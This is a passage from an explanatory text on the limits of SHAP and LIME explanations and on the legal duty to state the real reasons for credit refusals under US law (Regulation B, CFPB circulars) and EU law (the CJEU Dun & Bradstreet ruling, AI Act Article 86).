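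In one review, 77 of the papers examined (42.5%) treated explanations of a model as evidence about real outcomes. One paper, for example, took SHAP values to reveal what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and based advice to managers on them. The share was 16.1% (9 of 56) in leading journals and about 54% elsewhere, so the overall percentage depends heavily on how many of the papers came from leading journals.

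The review looked for claims about the world, whether or not they were causal. Its instructions to GPT-5.2 counted even "X is associated with higher Y" as misuse if Y was the real outcome, so many of the 77 papers may have claimed only an association. The review also examined what researchers wrote, not what they believed. Wang and colleagues describe their criteria as strict, but it is unclear how strictly they applied them, because the criteria required a severity score of 4 and the scale in their printed instructions stops at 3.

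Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims found in published papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that the feature matters more than another to the underlying phenomenon. They object to all three, although only the third goes beyond the model.

Some researchers do warn their readers. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on fertility treatment, says that a high SHAP score for embryo quality isn't evidence that changing embryo quality would alter the chance of a live birth.

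### When attributions match real effects

A conclusion can be true even if the explanation doesn't justify it. To see how often such conclusions are true, Wang and colleagues created 81 datasets where they knew every feature's real effect. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and varied in how complicated the effects were. For each dataset, they trained many models and generated explanations for the best.

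They first checked directions. For SHAP, they changed one feature $j$, held the others fixed, and counted how often the attribution moved the same way as the true outcome:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(e_j(x') - e_j(x)\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(G(x') - G(x)\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered case, $e_j$ is the feature's attribution and $G$ is the process that generates the outcome. For LIME, they used the sign of the feature's weight. They also compared each tool's ranking of feature importance with the ranking it gave when applied to $G$ itself.

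Both tools did well on average but badly on some datasets. In the worst cases, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing, and the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5. More accurate models tended to have better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee good ones. In one dataset, ten models had accuracies within three percentage points of each other, yet the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

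Correlated features caused the most failures. In a third of the datasets, one feature was an exact copy of another, so no one could tell from the data which of the two had the effect, and some failures were unavoidable. The test was otherwise easy, because each dataset contained every feature that affected the outcome, which few real datasets do.

Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether they agree. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with how closely the explanations matched the real effects.

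| What the models agreed on | SHAP ranking | LIME ranking | SHAP direction | LIME direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of features | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Predictions | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Agreement between models about which features are important is a useful sign that the ranking is right, but agreement on predictions is almost no evidence of that. Neither reliably shows whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, which someone needs to know before trying to change it. In real data, agreement could also be misleading if a cause is missing, because all the models may rely on the same substitute for it.

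Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing them with other methods. In one study they praise, researchers used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions.

### From beliefs to decisions

Studies of recourse often ask people what they would do. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had participants choose which of two sets of changes they would be more willing to make to get a loan. Their choices show which advice they prefer, but not whether they would follow it or whether it would work.

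In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 people play a series of investment games with money at stake. In each game, an investor with 10 units could keep them or lend them to a borrower, who would either repay, leaving the investor with 20, or keep everything. An investor who cares only about average earnings should lend if the chance of repayment is above one half. Participants saw ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness.

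They first made ten decisions without help. They then made 20 with an AI system's predictions, and some participants also saw LIME explanations. Finally, they decided again on the original ten borrowers without help. While visible, the explanations more than tripled the weight people gave to competitiveness and nearly doubled the weight they gave to patience, the traits that LIME showed as most important. People who had seen explanations continued to weigh the traits differently after the AI was gone, while the predictions alone had no significant lasting effect.

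This shows that an explanation of a model can change later decisions, but those decisions weren't necessarily mistaken. The traits did help predict repayment, and an investor choosing a borrower doesn't need to know whether patience causes people to repay. That question would matter to someone who hoped to improve repayment by teaching borrowers patience.

In a second study by Bauer and colleagues, 153 property professionals estimated apartment prices with the help of SHAP. Across both studies, people more readily accepted explanations that fitted their existing beliefs. Explanations could therefore strengthen a misconception, and a correct explanation that contradicted it might have little effect.

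## Reasons for refusing credit: whether the law demands the actual cause

A lender that refuses someone credit often has a legal duty to explain why, and the explanation has to meet a legal standard whether or not it convinces the applicant. In the United States, the reasons have to be factors the lender actually used. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has set a similar standard for automated credit scores. A surrogate that names a feature the model ignores fails both standards, even if its outputs closely match the model's. When several explanations are true, the lender has some freedom to choose among them.

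### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. It also requires a lender that takes "adverse action" to give the applicant a written statement of specific reasons, or to tell her how to get one. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to tell the applicant that she didn't reach a qualifying score.

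The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system can list only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out any principal reason. It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If she passed the automated stage and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

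Many of these letters are based on official sample forms with a checklist of reasons, but a lender can't just tick the closest item. An official note, reprinted by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but disregards those from finance companies. That lender should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

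American law requires lenders to give model-level causes, in the sense used for the drowning forecasts. It doesn't matter whether an old car makes anyone less likely to repay. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter may say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. A letter can therefore be accurate and still give the applicant poor advice, even without the side effects that complicate a raise or a withdrawal from savings.

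### Choosing the principal reasons

Under the commentary, a lender can identify the principal reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and list the factors where she fell furthest short. It can also compare her points with the average among all applicants, or use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

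The two comparisons can give different answers. Take the refused applicant from Beckers's bank, where savings count five times as much as income. She has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| | Points for income | Points for savings |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 75,000 | 125,000 |
| Average of people who just passed | 78,000 | 150,000 |
| Her shortfall | 3,000 | 25,000 |
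| Average of all applicants | 90,000 | 137,500 |
| Her shortfall | 15,000 | 12,500 |

Savings is the main reason under the first comparison, and income is under the second. With only two factors, the letter can list both. But the CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, so if a system uses 30 factors, the choice of comparison can determine which ones the letter lists.

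When a formula adds up separate points for each factor, as this one does, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as interventional Shapley values, apart from the sign:

$$\phi_j = s_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[s_j(X_j)\big]$$

Here $s_j(x_j)$ is the applicant's points for factor $j$, and the second term is the average over all applicants. A lender that listed the factors with the most negative values would therefore choose the same reasons as under one of the approved methods. Conditional Shapley values are riskier for the lender because they can assign a nonzero value to a factor that the formula never scores.

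Neural networks fit these rules less well. In these models, the effect of income may depend on savings, so neither factor has its own points to compare with an average. The lender then has to choose a more general method, and it is unclear how anyone would decide whether its results are "substantially similar" to those of a calculation that can't be done for such a model.

### What the bureau said about black boxes

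The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, states that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. A lender can't use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

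In a footnote, the bureau pointed out that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". This is somewhat too pessimistic about checking a single reason. A lender can test the factor named in a letter by changing only that entry and rerunning its own model, as often as it likes. Checking that the letter includes every principal reason is harder, since the lender has to search through combinations of factors and decide which effects are large enough to count.

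The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the same principle to the checklist in the sample forms. A lender that uses the checklist complies with the law only if the reasons it ticks are specific and are the principal reasons for its decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. In the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the acting director explained that the bureau now issues guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. He described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

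In the notice, the acting director wrote that many of the documents had gone against the wording of the law. He criticised one about fees in particular, but made no specific objection to either circular on credit refusals. The National Consumer Law Center's summary (NCLC, 2025) is therefore not quite right that the notice contains no challenge to the conclusions of any of the documents.

The bureau may have returned to the subject since then. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage professionals, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that restates the duty for machine-learning models. The description closely resembles the 2022 circular, so Liput may have confused the two.

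The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not the circulars, and the commentary about factors "actually considered or scored" remains in place. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One of the changes could make those reasons more important. The regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that put one group at a disadvantage, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has more need to know what the lender actually used.

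Enforcement may now be weaker. When the bureau withdrew the circulars, it also announced that it would reduce its own enforcement to what the law requires and leave more to other federal agencies and the states.

### An Austrian phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The customer, whom the court calls CK, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

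The firm had sent CK a score and told her it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm gave her no further information, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU's judgment in case C-203/22, the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the firm's actual profiling had led to the refusal.

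The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The list would have helped her test the formula, but it couldn't have replaced it. If two factors always occurred together among the people listed, their scores would have been consistent with a formula that used either one, just as the morning's rulings were consistent with both the GED and the T-shirt.

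The Viennese court worried that companies could give people false information if people had no way to check it, and asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data were used and how.

The court considered that just handing over an algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation concerns the data the system took into account, so a company can't base it on a feature the system ignores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it has to give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator with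 that information could also check whether the explanation is true.

The European standard is stricter than the American one in one respect, because it requires companies to explain how they used a person's data, while American lenders need not explain how a factor affected their decision.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

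It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the main duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm COBALT names credit assessment among the systems with the later date. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could reply that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying them were also postponed.

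It is also debatable whether Article 86 requires the actual cause. An explanation of "the main elements of the decision" would be hard to call meaningful if it named something that played no part, but the article has no equivalent of the American phrase "actually considered or scored". The GDPR ruling already provides an equivalent for automated credit scores.

### A letter based on the wrong feature

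Suppose a lender's model *f* refuses anyone whose loan payments would exceed 40% of income and does not use how long they have lived at their address. In the lender's records, people who moved recently nearly always ask for loans that are large for their income. The surrogate "refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years" matches *f* on 980 of 1,000 applications, so its fidelity is 0.98. The lender refuses an applicant whose payments would take 45% of her income and gives "length of residence" as the reason.

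Under the American commentary, the letter is wrong because it lists a factor that the model did not score and omits the principal reason. Both faults would remain even with a fidelity of 1. In Europe, the letter would not show her which of her data the lender had used. If it added that she would have got the loan had she lived at the same address for two years, that would also be false.

Even if *f* receives the length of residence as an input, it can't have been a principal reason for the decision if its value never affects the output. The lender couldn't justify the letter by arguing that the model "considered" it.

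A different surrogate might correctly identify the payments but put the limit at 43% instead of 40%. An American letter based on it would still be accurate, because the letter only has to name the factor. But if a European lender used the surrogate to tell the applicant what would have changed the result, it would give her the wrong figure, as the straight line did in the law school example.

### Whether a good justification would be enough

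Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, holds that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which need not be the reason that produced it. On this view, a lender could defend refusing credit by showing that it had good grounds to refuse, even if nobody could give a faithful account of how its neural network reached the result.

Babic and Cohen's answer is that people who ask why want the operative reason, partly so that they can plan. An applicant who hears that her savings are too low will try to save more. If low savings would have justified the refusal but the model refused her for something else, she may save for a year and get the same answer. (Babic and Cohen have since moved closer to Hadfield, in their 2026 article with Savulescu.)

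The purposes of the American duty to give reasons mostly support requiring the actual cause. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB drew these purposes from court rulings and a Senate report. One is to let people correct mistakes. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly records an unpaid debt, and the model refuses her because of it. Her savings are also low, which would have been a good reason to refuse her. A letter about her savings would justify the decision, but she would not learn from it that her file contains an error.

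Another purpose is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who know they must disclose their reasons will avoid forbidden ones. This works only if the disclosed reasons are the real ones. A lender that took race into account could nearly always find some weakness in the applicant's finances to justify a refusal, and the surrogates in the bail experiment show how easily an explanation can omit race.

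Hadfield's demand does cover something that an accurate letter leaves out. An applicant who learns that the age of her car counted against her still doesn't know whether lenders ought to judge people by their cars, and American law doesn't require the lender to address that in the letter. To challenge the policy, and not just the accuracy of her file, she needs the lender to justify it. That is a good reason to require a justification in addition to the operative reason, but not to accept one in its place.

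A justification could help people plan if the lender had to honor it. Suppose the lender promised to approve an applicant once her savings reached a stated amount. She could then rely on that promise even if savings had nothing to do with the first refusal. But the lender would have to approve some people whom its model still rejected, so it would have a strong incentive to find out the model's real reasons before making the promise.

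### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues warned that a bank that expects a refused applicant to contest its decision can pick whichever true explanation is hardest to challenge. They therefore think post hoc explanations can't serve the law's purpose when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests.

The bank can get the explanation it likes by varying the explanation method and its settings, and Bordt and colleagues argue that an outsider can't detect this. At best, the outsider can check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. That check raised doubts in CK's case, where a good score accompanied a refusal, but a careful company would not give an explanation that conflicts with its decision.

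The rule about factors "actually considered or scored" removes some of this freedom. The bank can't use a surrogate that attributes a refusal to a factor the model ignores, however well the surrogate fits the model. But the rule still lets the bank choose among true explanations, and the commentary allows some of that choice by approving several methods. The bank in the worked example could list either income or savings first without breaking any rule.

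Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to trust the owner of a black box with any discretion, it has to ban the black box and require models that people can understand. This wouldn't settle which reasons a lender should list, since even the bank's very simple formula gave two answers. The main benefit of publishing a formula would be that any applicant could work out what the bank's letter had left out.

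A regulator could also reduce lenders' discretion without banning anything, by setting one method and one comparison group for all of them in advance. A bank could then not choose its comparison after seeing which factors it would have to disclose. The method would still be somewhat arbitrary and might list factors that applicants can't change, but it would apply to everyone equally.
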